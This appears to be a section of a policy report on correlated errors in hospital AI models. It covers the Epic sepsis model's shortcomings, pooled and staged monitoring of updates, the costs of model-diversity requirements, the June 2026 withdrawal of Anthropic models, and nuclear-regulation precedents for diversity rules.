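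Michigan's 2,552 sepsis cases were enough to make the model's 33% sensitivity obvious without pooled data. Any large hospital could have found the problem by comparing the alerts with a good record of who had sepsis. Staff could see the false alarms, but no alert drew their attention to the cases the model missed. Sánchez notes that clinicians can recognise an answer that plainly contradicts the patient in front of them, whereas routine use did not reveal how poorly the model performed across all patients.

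Epic had tested the model using a different definition of sepsis. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan news report, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. A hospital that checked the model against its own billing codes could therefore have missed the problem too.

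The model also seems to have relied on clinicians' own suspicions. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance in a later evaluation that used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. If the model depends on doctors ordering tests, it is a poor check on doctors who haven't thought of sepsis.

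The 2021 figures show some of this overlap. The model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, and 1,030 of those patients still got antibiotics in time. The other 679 had neither an alert nor timely treatment, compared with about 577 if the model's misses and late treatment had been independent. Doctors might have treated many of the 679 late anyway, so not all of those delays can be attributed to the model.

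### How far the correction has spread

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, a new type that each hospital can tune on its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. It did better than the old version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. False alarms remained common. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

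The repair has not reached everyone. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. That was three years after Epic released the second version and four years after the Michigan results.

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis of outside tests of Epic's models, in which the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies tested first-generation models and that the current one allows for differences between sites. That is a fair defense of the new model, but patients at hospitals that kept the old one don't benefit from the update.

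Local differences are one reason a seller can't quickly roll out a better model. In Wong and colleagues' study, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Using 37 at Michigan would have missed many more cases. Each of the four health systems tuned the model before using it, so they no longer ran the same one. This may reduce the errors they share, but a fault at one might also not show up at the others.

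### What forty hospitals can see that one cannot

Pooling matters more for rare faults. Suppose a model assesses 20,000 patients a year at each of forty hospitals and ordinarily misses a certain dangerous presentation in 2 of every 10,000. A fault then adds one more miss per 10,000.

A single hospital would expect 4 misses a year without the fault and 6 with it. Six or more would occur in about a fifth of years without the fault, so that count would be weak evidence of it. The table shows how likely the hospitals are to detect the fault with an alarm that goes off by chance less than once in 1,000 such periods.

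| Data | Expected misses without the fault | Expected misses with it | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, one year | 4 | 6 | 2% |
| Forty hospitals, three months | 40 | 60 | about 40% |
| Forty hospitals, six months | 80 | 120 | 83% |
| Forty hospitals, one year | 160 | 240 | over 99% |

This supports the case for a single model only if the hospitals learn what happened to their patients. If only a tenth of the misses are ever discovered, because people recover, die at home or get care elsewhere, the chance of detecting the shared error after a year falls from over 99% to about 10%.

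Analysts also have to count misses in the particular presentation the fault affects, because a count of all misses can hide it. If the model misses something in 1% of all patients, the forty hospitals would record about 8,000 misses a year, give or take 89 by chance, and the fault's extra 80 would be too few to stand out. Someone has to suspect that presentation first, so a puzzled clinician at one site still matters.

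A fault that was there from the first day causes no rise in misses, so a count of 240 every year looks normal. If half of the hospitals used another model without the fault, they would record about 80 misses and the rest about 120, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. As critics point out, a health system that uses only one model can't make this comparison.

Pooling data by merging hospitals' records can also hide a fault. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* describes a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital system and 1.2% of those from another. On the combined data, the model scored an AUC of 0.931, while ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. Much of the model's apparent skill could therefore have come from recognising the hospital, and its AUC was only 0.815 at a third hospital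 system. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing each site separately and comparing the results, which also meant that no patient data had to leave a site.

Comparing hospitals that share a model can reveal where it is weak, but not an error it makes equally at all of them. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version of the sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

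### When treatment changes the answer

Even with good records, patient outcomes may give a misleading measure of the model's accuracy, because clinicians act on its predictions. Suppose 100 patients are heading for sepsis and the model flags 60 of them. Staff treat those 60 early, and 30 never develop it. The records then contain 70 cases of sepsis, 30 of them flagged. The model's measured sensitivity is therefore 43%, although it flagged 60% of the patients who were heading for sepsis, and the 30 patients whose sepsis was prevented count as false alarms.

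Treatments that prevent a predicted outcome can make a useful model look less accurate. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such treatments confounding medical interventions. A monitoring system that counts every fall in AUC as a fault could switch off a model that is saving lives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a harmful model can also look accurate. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, more of those patients will die, as the model predicted.

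Sepsis alerts can also make the model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both orders. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new model was introduced, which suggests the effect was small.

Two hospitals using the same model could measure its accuracy differently and wrongly conclude that one of them had a fault. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area without showing staff its scores. Its AUC was 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when judged hour by hour on whether a high score meant that sepsis would follow within eight hours. The hourly figure fell to 0.53 when the researchers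 simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff. They tested the model without local tuning, which would probably have improved it.

Some outcomes also take too long to arrive. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome instead. For a model that predicts survival at 30 days, a hospital could track how well it predicts survival at five days and investigate if those predictions get worse.

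### Who is looking

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they test it. According to Chang and colleagues, 82% of them checked at least some models for accuracy in 2024 (71% checked all or most), 74% checked for bias (57% for all or most), and 79% evaluated or monitored models after introducing them (58% for all or most). The survey doesn't show how thorough the checks were, and about half of hospitals didn't respond. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in the 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals with such models had tested accuracy on their own data.

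Hospitals may soon have less information from sellers to test against. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) explains that a proposed federal rule, HTI-5, would no longer require model cards (standard descriptions of a model) for AI inside certified record systems.

Official reporting systems catch some faults and miss others. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recall events, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. But *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

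ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, is trying to fill part of this gap. In *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, Taylor (2026) reported in August 2026 that the nonprofit had opened its Problem Reporting Network to AI errors and near misses. Since 1972, the network has let health workers report faulty devices confidentially. ECRI's staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if there is a wider danger. ECRI could therefore connect an odd case in Ohio with another in Texas, which neither hospital could do alone.

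Reporting can only connect cases that people recognise. In ECRI's survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality and safety, 31% had come across an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading, and 35% weren't sure whether they had. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Staff also stay silent when reporting is complicated or they fear blame, according to TechTarget's account of ECRI's work. Reports can therefore prompt an investigation but are less useful for settling it, partly because nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many patients the model assessed.

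### When the update is the fault

An update can introduce a shared error into a system that was working well. Carey's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* describes a case at University Hospitals in Cleveland, where an AI checks lung-cancer scans for calcium in the heart's arteries. More calcium means a higher risk of heart disease. The seller replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 systemwide and promised better performance.

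Radiologists noticed a change, so researchers ran both versions on the same 110 patients. The new version found eight of ten known stents (tubes that hold an artery open), while the old one found none. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score dropped from 452.7 to 288.5. Eighteen patients moved from the moderate category to minimal, and one from severe to minimal.

Comparing two versions of a model can show that the results changed, but it can't establish which version is right. The radiologists preferred the old version in most cases, which is some evidence that the new scores were too low. The hospital stopped relying on the new version. Central control had made the update easy for the seller to install, but it also kept the hospital from automatically going back to the old version, so the hospital had to work out a solution with the seller.

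The seller had made the change under a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves in advance certain kinds of update and the tests they must pass. Such a plan can require the new version to be compared with the old one before release. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease, that had to meet the original accuracy targets and do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. Few companies have such plans (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

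### Keeping a reference inside a single-model system

A health system that uses one model can still have a basis for comparison if it releases an update in stages, starting with a few hospitals while the rest stay on the old version. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends staged release where appropriate, along with records of each version and preset rules for stopping or reversing an update.

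Staged release helps mainly because outcomes take time to arrive. Suppose an update makes the model in the earlier example miss an extra 1 in 1,000 patients, and hospitals learn of each miss two months later. They would need results from 10,000 patients to have about an 85% chance of detecting the fault. Forty hospitals would assess that many patients in less than five days, but the update would cause about 143 extra misses by the time the outcomes were known. Two hospitals would need three months plus the two-month wait, but the update would cause only about 17 extra misses.

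If the update instead corrected a fault of the same size, a five-month delay would cause about 317 avoidable misses at the other 38 hospitals. An urgent correction may therefore need to go everywhere at once, provided each hospital can switch back. Two hospitals would also be far too few to detect the rarer fault in the table, which would raise their expected misses from 8 to 12 a year.

Another method is to run the old version silently beside the new one, as Wong and colleagues' four health systems did after the switch. Every patient then has two scores, and reviewers can concentrate on the patients for whom the versions disagree. This requires far fewer patients than a comparison between hospitals, which is why 110 scans were enough in Cleveland. But if both versions were trained on the same faulty labels, they will give the same wrong answers. Running a different model silently at a few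 sites could reveal some of these errors.

Neither method shows whether the alerts help patients. To find out, a health system needs a comparison group, preferably chosen at random, whose clinicians don't see the alerts. Withholding alerts is easiest to justify before a model becomes part of routine care. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently but couldn't, because the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

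The four systems switched to the new sepsis model at different times between August 2023 and November 2024, in effect an unplanned staged release. The combined results didn't appear until February 2026. If the systems had agreed on a method for comparing sites and made someone responsible for doing it, the hospitals that switched last could have learned from those that switched first.

### Treating AI failure like an outbreak

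*Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* proposes to create that responsibility by borrowing from public-health preparedness. High-impact models would need independent tests at different kinds of hospital before release, and contracts would guarantee the right to return to an earlier version. An observatory would then combine routine performance figures with complaints, sellers' notices and outside studies, and closely follow selected "sentinel" hospitals. Someone would have the authority to pause the model if results crossed a preset limit. After a failure, a coordinating body modelled on the World Health Organization's outbreak-response network would help hospitals investigate and share what they learned.

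The paper notes that the analogy is limited because a faulty model doesn't spread from person to person. Containment therefore means switching the model off or reverting to an earlier version, not quarantine. The paper doesn't estimate how many people such failures harm, and it leaves open the cost and legal basis of its observatories.

Its most useful idea is to decide in advance who can stop a model and on what evidence, since the sepsis model stayed in use long after the evidence against it was public. Sentinel hospitals would suit large faults like that one, because they would have the resources to establish each patient's true diagnosis. They would be less useful for rare faults. In the earlier example, four hospitals that found every miss would have about a 10% chance of detecting the fault within a year, the same as forty hospitals that found a tenth of the misses. Pausing a model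 on a false alarm also does harm, because every hospital loses a working model at once.

### Finding the patients already affected

Correcting a model helps future patients, but hospitals also have to find the patients it has already assessed incorrectly, who may still have an undiagnosed disease. English GPs had to do this after the QRISK2 fault. The preparedness proposal calls for records of which model version was active for each patient and when, along with logs of its alerts. Hospitals also need the information the model received at the time, because a later correction to the patient's record could change the score.

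With these records, a health system can run the corrected model on old cases and list the patients whose answers change. This is simpler with one model because every hospital can use the same procedure, but the list may be very long. If the fault in the pooled example lasted three years, it would have affected about 240 of 2.4 million patients. If the corrected model gave a different answer for 1% of patients, staff would have 24,000 records to check, which would take 4,000 hours at ten minutes each. Knowing exactly which presentation the model missed would shorten the list considerably, so a thorough investigation of the cause also helps staff find the affected patients sooner.

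## What a diversity requirement could demand, and what it would cost

There are at least six ways a law, an insurer or a purchasing contract could push health systems to rely on more than one model. They differ in which correlated errors they reduce: those that follow one patient from one step of care to the next, those that affect similar patients at different hospitals, and those that start everywhere at once. Health systems could easily comply with some of these requirements on paper without making correlated errors rarer.

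| Requirement | Correlated errors it reduces | How to meet it in name only | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on one model's market share | Between hospitals and in time | Sell one base model under two brands | Hospitals that have to switch |
| Different models at different sites | Between hospitals and in time, and for patients who change hospital | Buy two products built on one base model | Patients at the sites with the weaker model |
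| A second independent reader for high-stakes steps | Within one patient's care, and some of those between hospitals | Show the second reader the first one's answer | The hospital, in fees and staff time |
| Random variation in borderline decisions | Repeated rejection of one patient by several programmes | Use the same random draw for every programme | Patients just above the cut-off |
| A tested standby model | In time, once someone notices the fault | Sign a contract and never connect the model | The hospital, for a model it rarely uses |
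| A measured limit on shared errors | Whichever ones the test covers | Test on easy cases | Whoever establishes the true diagnoses |

### A cap on market share

Creel and Hellman would make it illegal for one company, or one company's algorithms, to dominate a sector of hiring or lending. Hedden and Raghavan cite this as an example of how far critics of monoculture would go.

A cap on the market share of a hospital AI model would first have to define market share. Epic has 43.7% of US acute care hospitals but 56.9% of the beds. If one of its models had the same reach, it would satisfy a 50% cap that counted hospitals but break one that counted beds. Under the bed-based cap, hospitals with about 7% of the country's beds would have to switch to something else, perhaps less accurate. If the rule made the most recent buyers switch, much of the burden could fall on small hospitals, which tend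 to adopt AI later.

A national cap also wouldn't stop a single health system from running one model in all its hospitals. And unless the cap applied to base models, two rival products built on the same base model could satisfy it while sharing most of their errors. To enforce a cap on base models, regulators would need an up-to-date record of which one each product runs on.

Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm makes every decision. With several, the outcomes depend on how the algorithms interact.

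### Splitting patients between two models

Suppose a health system has 100,000 yes-or-no cases a year, such as scans that either show a fracture or don't. Model A is wrong on 5% of them, model B on 7%, and both on the same 2%.

If A reads every case, the health system makes 5,000 errors a year. If half the hospitals use A and half use B, the average error rate rises to 6%, or 1,000 more errors a year. In return, a fault in either model affects only half the patients.

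That is a lot of extra errors to accept in exchange for smaller faults. Suppose each model has a 3% chance each year of a fault that would add 10,000 errors if the model read every case. Over a century, a health system that used only A could expect three such faults and 30,000 extra errors. With a split, it could expect six faults of 5,000 errors each, for the same total. Halving the size of each fault would therefore add 100,000 ordinary errors over the century. A split makes much more sense if the two models are about equally accurate, because it then adds few or no ordinary errors.

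When patients change hospitals, the second model can correct some of the first one's errors. B is right in 60% of the cases that A gets wrong, and A is right in 71% of the cases that B gets wrong. If a quarter of misdiagnosed patients went to a hospital using the other model, and doctors there trusted the right answer, the corrections would cancel out the 1,000 extra errors. But patients who chose their second hospital at random would find the other model only half the time, so half of all misdiagnosed patients would have to seek a second opinion to reach that quarter, which seems unlikely for most conditions.

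### Using one model to check the other

The health system could instead run both models on every case and send disagreements to a clinician. The models disagree in 8% of cases, with only A wrong in 3% and only B wrong in 5%. The 2% that both get wrong go through without warning.

The clinician has to be good at resolving disagreements. Always siding with A would be right in five out of eight disagreements, so a clinician who did worse than that would make the results less accurate than A alone. If clinicians resolve 90% of disagreements correctly, the final error rate is 2.8% (the 2% of cases with errors that no disagreement reveals, plus a tenth of the 8% with disagreements).

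The next table shows how the value of the second reader depends on the overlap. It uses illustrative prices of $2 a case for B and $30 a review, for ten minutes of a clinician's time.

| Cases both models get wrong | Cases sent to a clinician | Final error rate | Errors avoided per year | Cost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% (independent) | 11.3% | 1.5% | 3,520 | $153 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.0% | 3,000 | $167 |
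| 2% | 8% | 2.8% | 2,200 | $200 |
| 3% | 6% | 3.6% | 1,400 | $271 |
| 4% | 4% | 4.4% | 600 | $533 |
| 4.5% | 3% | 4.8% | 200 | $1,450 |
| 5% | 2% | 5.2% | 200 more errors | – |

The cost per avoided error rises slowly at first as the overlap grows. At an overlap of 2%, almost six times the independence baseline, each avoided error costs only about a third more than it would if the models were independent. Above 4% the cost climbs steeply, because the hospital still pays B's full fee for very few corrections. If avoiding an error is worth $500, the second reader is worth paying for only up to an overlap of about 3.9%. Above 4.75%, clinicians make more errors in the reviews than they correct.

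It therefore makes sense to limit the requirement to high-stakes steps. If the error rates were the same there, checking the most dangerous tenth of cases would cost $44,000 a year instead of $440,000, and each avoided error would matter more.

The hospital should also compare B with other uses of the same staff time. If clinicians reviewed 8,000 cases at random, they would see only about 400 of A's errors, compared with 3,000 among the disagreements. Reviewing the 8,000 cases where A's confidence was lowest would probably find many more errors than random review, and would save B's fee of $200,000. However, A's confidence may be high for patients whose disease it can't recognise, and those errors are the most likely to recur at every hospital.

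A second reader can also be independent in name only. He and Yu call this "nominal diversity" when reviewers differ only in things such as the model version, the instructions or the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices). They show that the apparent number of independent sources depends on how far back someone traces them. Two reviewers that get data through separate interfaces look like two sources until someone finds that both interfaces query the same database. Tracing further can only lower the count or leave it unchanged, so a hospital that stops early may look safer than it is. A rule would therefore have to list the shared faults that a hospital must check for.

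### Drawing lots near the cut-off

Some critics would accept a shared model but vary its borderline decisions. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel argues that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably object to the system if a cheap, practical alternative would exclude fewer people. Her preferred alternative is for each firm to randomise its own decisions.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) describes how to add randomness when there aren't enough places for everyone. In one version, half the places go to the people with the highest scores. The rest go by lottery to the people nearest the cut-off, with better odds for higher scores. If a care programme had 100 places for 400 patients, the top 50 would get places and the next 100 would enter a lottery for the other 50.

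In their simulations, a lottery of this kind reduced expected utility (here, the share of places that go to people who would benefit) by about 2%. When there were at least three decision-makers, it also reduced the share of people whom everyone rejected by more than 20%. On Swiss records of unemployed people, the loss in expected utility was 0.8%.

They lost even less by using the lottery where models disagreed. They trained 11 models on different random samples of the Swiss data, gave places to everyone all 11 selected, and drew lots for the remaining places, with better odds for people selected by more models. For one type of model, the loss was 0.2%, compared with 0.6% for a lottery near the cut-off that randomised as many places.

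The moral case for a lottery is strongest when people's claims are nearly equal. Jain and colleagues think that two patients with a 51% and a 49% chance of surviving with a donor kidney should both have some chance of getting it, but they don't want a lottery when the chances of survival are 99% and 1%. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, also argues that fixed cut-offs can be unfair, and adds that a person may have a claim against a group of institutions rather than any one of them. For example, no particular bank owes a creditworthy person a loan, but that person has a complaint if every bank refuses. A patient who needs a scarce treatment could have a similar claim against a health service as a whole. Other philosophers doubt that having had a chance is worth anything to the people who lose.

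A lottery reduces the number of people who miss out only if one person can take more than one place. Suppose three programmes each have 100 places and rank the same 400 patients with the same model. If patients can join all three, the same 100 people get every place and 300 get nothing. If each programme instead runs a separate lottery, with roughly equal odds for everyone in it, about 262 get nothing. But if each patient can take only one place, 300 patients get one and 100 go without, with or without a lottery. In that case, a lottery changes only who misses out, and some patients just above the cut-off lose their places.

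The three programmes would also have to run separate draws. If they shared one draw, or if the others copied the first result from the patient's record, 300 people would again get nothing. Jain and colleagues don't accept the natural inconsistency of human decisions as a substitute, because human biases can still concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

Lotteries are suited to rationing, as when hospitals used them to allocate COVID-19 treatments, but not to diagnosis. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials from their proposal because a court has to judge each defendant on the facts, not in comparison with other defendants. Diagnosis is similar, because whether a scan shows a fracture doesn't depend on other patients' scans. A patient with a borderline scan needs another test or another reader rather than a randomly chosen diagnosis.

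Hedden and Raghavan object that a shared model can make random choices too, so a health system could hold lotteries without buying a second model. They also doubt that being screened in for human consideration helps someone who doesn't get the job. This objection is weaker in medicine, because a nurse who sees a borderline patient referred by the model may find a disease without taking a diagnosis away from anyone else.

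### Training several models that seldom fail together

The cheapest way to comply with a diversity requirement might be to ask the current seller for several versions of its model. Cohen and colleagues proved results about when this would help. They wanted several models that are each accurate but seldom all wrong about the same person. Such models can agree about almost everyone, as long as their errors fall on different people.

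For retraining on the same data with new random numbers, the proof requires a kind of stability. With the random numbers held fixed, training on two different samples of the population must give the same answer about any particular person, except with a small probability ρ. This stability is compatible with diversity because if the answer hardly depends on the sample, an error about that person must come mostly from the random numbers, and new random numbers give another chance of getting it right.

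Suppose one training run is wrong about a patient with probability q, which must be less than half. For at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, k runs satisfy

P(all k are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 5% and ρ = 1%, the limit is 4% for two models and 0.8% for three, and it holds for 90% of datasets. If the models were trained on completely separate datasets, two would both be wrong only 0.25% of the time, and three would all be wrong only 0.0125% of the time. The guarantee is weak for small numbers of models, though actual results could be much better. Reducing ρ to 0.01% would lower the limits to 1.2% and 0.13%, but the minimum amount of data that the method is known to need would grow about 7,000-fold.

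Cohen and colleagues conclude that it is usually more practical to divide the data and train each model on its own part. Each model then learns from fewer records and may be less accurate. But they show that two models trained on separate halves can still have a better worst-case guarantee against joint error than two copies of one model trained on all the data.

That result assumes that the labels are correct and that some available rule would classify everyone correctly. Medical records rarely meet this standard. Without those assumptions, two models that are each wrong 5% of the time on average could both be wrong about the same patient anywhere from 0.25% to 5% of the time, even if they were trained on separate data. If Epic divided its patient records at random, both halves would contain the same kinds of miscoded diagnoses. Dividing them by hospital might work better if hospitals make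 different coding mistakes.

A shared base model limits the benefit too. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of having a blind spot for some kind of patient. Products built on it would miss half of those patients if it does and 1% if it doesn't. Two products on the same base model would both miss such a patient 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.35% for products on separate base models. Cohen and colleagues note that a seller generally can't repair such a blind spot by repeating only the last stage of training. A rule that accepted several versions from one seller would therefore have to take into account the data and base model each version used.

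### A standby model and the withdrawal of June 2026

A tested standby lets a hospital switch quickly once someone discovers a fault in its current model, though it doesn't stop that model from giving wrong answers. It also helps if the model becomes unavailable, as two of the most advanced models did in June 2026.

On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days.

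CXM's *What Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos Drama Really Means for Customer Experience Leaders* (2026) reports that, by some accounts, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to act. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, so customers couldn't read its terms. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, describes several weeks of uncertainty before the government suddenly lifted the ban.

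The only known claim that a health service lost access came from Alistair Carns, a British member of Parliament. In a post quoted by CXM, he wrote that British hospitals had been piloting "the most advanced AI model on the planet". He named no hospital in the quoted passage, and no hospital seems to have confirmed the claim. Fable 5 was so new that few hospitals, if any, can have depended on it for routine care.

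The same order a year later could have done far more damage, because hospitals and their suppliers would have had time to build the models into their products. Some hospitals might not have known which base model a product used until the order came.

In June, customers could fall back on Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which the order didn't affect. An older model from the same company can therefore be an adequate backup when customers lose access to a particular model. It is a worse choice if the whole company becomes unavailable or if both models share a blind spot. CXM advises businesses to keep working alternatives from more than one provider.

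Keeping a second model on standby reduces accuracy much less than splitting patients between two models. In the example of A and B, the health system would see about 5,750 cases during a three-week outage of A. B would make about 115 more errors on those cases than A would have, while splitting patients would add 1,000 errors every year.

Most of the cost is in keeping the standby ready, because it needs local thresholds, tests and staff training, just as the main model does. A hospital that has a contract with a second seller but hasn't done this work doesn't have a usable standby. The hospital could keep the standby ready by running it on a sample of cases without using the results in care, which would also show how often the two models disagree.

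The hospital would probably have to pay for this. According to CXM, lawyers at Bristows say most sellers' standard terms leave the customer to bear the risk of regulatory action.

### A limit on shared errors

A rule could limit how often a hospital's checks fail together, instead of specifying how many models it must use. The hospital would show that it meets the limit through a paired-error audit, and could choose any readers that passed. But as the audit example showed, a limit based on the independence baseline can favour a less accurate model, and so can an absolute limit.

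A and B are both wrong on 2% of cases, 5.7 times the 0.35% expected if their errors were independent, so they would fail almost any limit on that ratio. Suppose the hospital could instead pair A with model C, which is wrong on 20% of cases but errs independently of A. That pair would pass easily, and because A and C are both wrong on only 1% of cases, C would also look better than B under a limit on the share of cases both models get wrong.

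| A's partner | Both wrong | Cases sent to a clinician | Final error rate | Cost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (wrong on 7%) | 2% | 8% | 2.8% | $200 |
| C (wrong on 20%) | 1% | 23% | 3.3% | $524 |

With the same prices and clinicians as before, B is the better partner because C produces so many disagreements that clinicians' own mistakes outweigh the benefit of its independence. A better rule would limit both the error rate after review and the staff time the hospital could use to achieve it.

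To estimate a shared error rate of 2% to within about 0.4 percentage points, reviewers would need the true diagnosis in about 5,000 cases, including those on which the models agree. At $30 a case, establishing those diagnoses would cost $150,000, and much more if patients needed extra scans or biopsies. A small hospital couldn't afford to repeat this test after every update.

A national body could reduce the cost by testing every widely used model on the same cases. Once it had 5,000 confirmed diagnoses, it could run ten models on them and calculate the overlap in errors for all 45 pairs. It would have to keep the cases secret so that sellers couldn't train their models to pass. It would also have to replace cases as medical practice changed and include enough hard ones, since almost any pair of models would look safe without them. Hospitals would still need smaller local tests, because the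 overlap can differ from one hospital to another.

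## What regulators have required in nuclear power, aviation and health care

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's power reactors, has required certain kinds of diversity since 1984. It wrote a separate policy for digital controls in 1993 and relaxed it in 2023. Aviation regulators left decisions about diversity to aircraft designers. The results give some idea of what a hospital regulator could enforce.

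### The reactor shutdown rule of 1984

In an emergency, a reactor's trip system stops the nuclear reaction by driving control rods into the core, which engineers call a scram. From the mid-1960s, regulators worried that a single cause could disable the whole trip system. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, the industry resisted, and the two sides spent the 1970s exchanging studies.

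On February 22 and 25, 1983, the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically because both of its trip breakers stayed closed. Operators shut it down by hand both times, after about 30 seconds on February 25, and the core was not damaged. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the relays that open the breakers.

The NRC had already published three alternative rules for comment in 1981. The first would have set performance standards and required each plant to show by analysis that it met them. The second relied mainly on a programme to keep the trip system reliable. The third, proposed by a group of utilities, listed specific equipment for each manufacturer's reactors. Most utilities that commented wanted no rule. Commenters also objected that the first alternative had open-ended costs and that the second was hard to interpret.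 The final rule, published in the Federal Register on June 26, 1984, largely followed the third.

The current text, in eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, applies to all commercial reactors of the usual US types. Every pressurised water reactor, for example, must have equipment that starts the backup cooling water and stops the turbine if a scram fails. This equipment must be diverse from the trip system and independent of it, from the sensor's output to the final device that acts. An inspector can check this by tracing the circuit for shared parts.

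The NRC required diversity only where the existing equipment used identical parts. Trip systems already used several types of sensor to measure different things, so the NRC considered a common failure of the sensors unlikely, but the logic circuits and breakers were generally identical. The NRC didn't require the new equipment to withstand earthquakes, because an earthquake was unlikely to coincide with a failed scram. It also didn't require the new equipment to have its own backup, because the existing trip systems already had redundant parts.

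The NRC rejected some improvements as too expensive. A larger, automatic system for injecting boron, which stops the reaction without control rods, would have cut the remaining risk at some existing plants about sevenfold. But it would have cost around $24 million per plant, partly because an accidental injection would shut the plant down for a long time.

The new equipment didn't obviously address what had gone wrong at Salem. According to NRC meeting minutes, an adviser, W. Kerr, asked how a second scram system would fix a failure caused by poor maintenance and management. If the same staff neglected both systems, both could fail. The 1984 rule didn't require a second scram system for Westinghouse reactors, such as Salem's. The NRC judged the benefit marginally worth the cost, but its earlier proposals hadn't clearly included this requirement, so it planned to propose it separately for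 public comment. The rule still doesn't include it. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the rule came too late, because other measures had already reduced the hazard.

### The 1993 policy on digital controls

The trip systems of the 1980s were mostly analog. Manufacturers then began to design reactors with digital controls, which introduced a new common cause of failure. In a policy paper, SECY-93-087, NRC staff warned that supposedly redundant channels could share software, so one programming error might disable them all. Software experts the staff consulted agreed that safety-critical software needed a backup that didn't use software, because the software's reliability was hard to estimate.

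The staff first proposed such a backup but then accepted different digital equipment too, after comments from manufacturers and others. The commissioners relaxed the proposal further. Their decision, in NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*, had four parts:

1. The applicant assesses whether the design has enough diversity and enough layers of defence against common-mode failures.
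2. It analyses each such failure together with each accident in the plant's safety report, using realistic assumptions instead of worst-case ones.
3. If a common-mode failure could disable a safety function, the applicant provides a different means of performing that function or another suitable one. It must document why the same failure is unlikely to disable both.
4. The control room has independent displays and controls that let operators run the critical safety functions by hand.

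The third part, the diversity requirement, puts the burden of proof on the applicant. A hospital version would make a health system explain why its second reader is unlikely to repeat the first one's errors, and a contract with a second vendor wouldn't be enough.

The NRC's safety advisers thought the agency's staff placed too much emphasis on diversity, the use of different kinds of equipment for the same function. In NRC's *Diversity*, a letter to the agency's chairman, they complained that nobody had quantified the benefit beyond saying that identical systems are more likely to fail together. They asked whether an elevator with a steel cable should have a backup made of Manila rope. The second-best option is usually less reliable, and keeping two kinds of equipment requires more spare parts, manuals and training. Plant staff also have to decide what to do when two credible instruments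 disagree.

The advisers took more seriously the idea of backing up an electric pump with a steam-driven one, because it addresses a known common cause of failure. The same distinction is useful for hospitals. A second sepsis model added "for diversity" is hard to evaluate, but if the first model was trained on billing codes, a health system can say what it expects from a second trained on laboratory-confirmed diagnoses.

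### The problem of different nameplates

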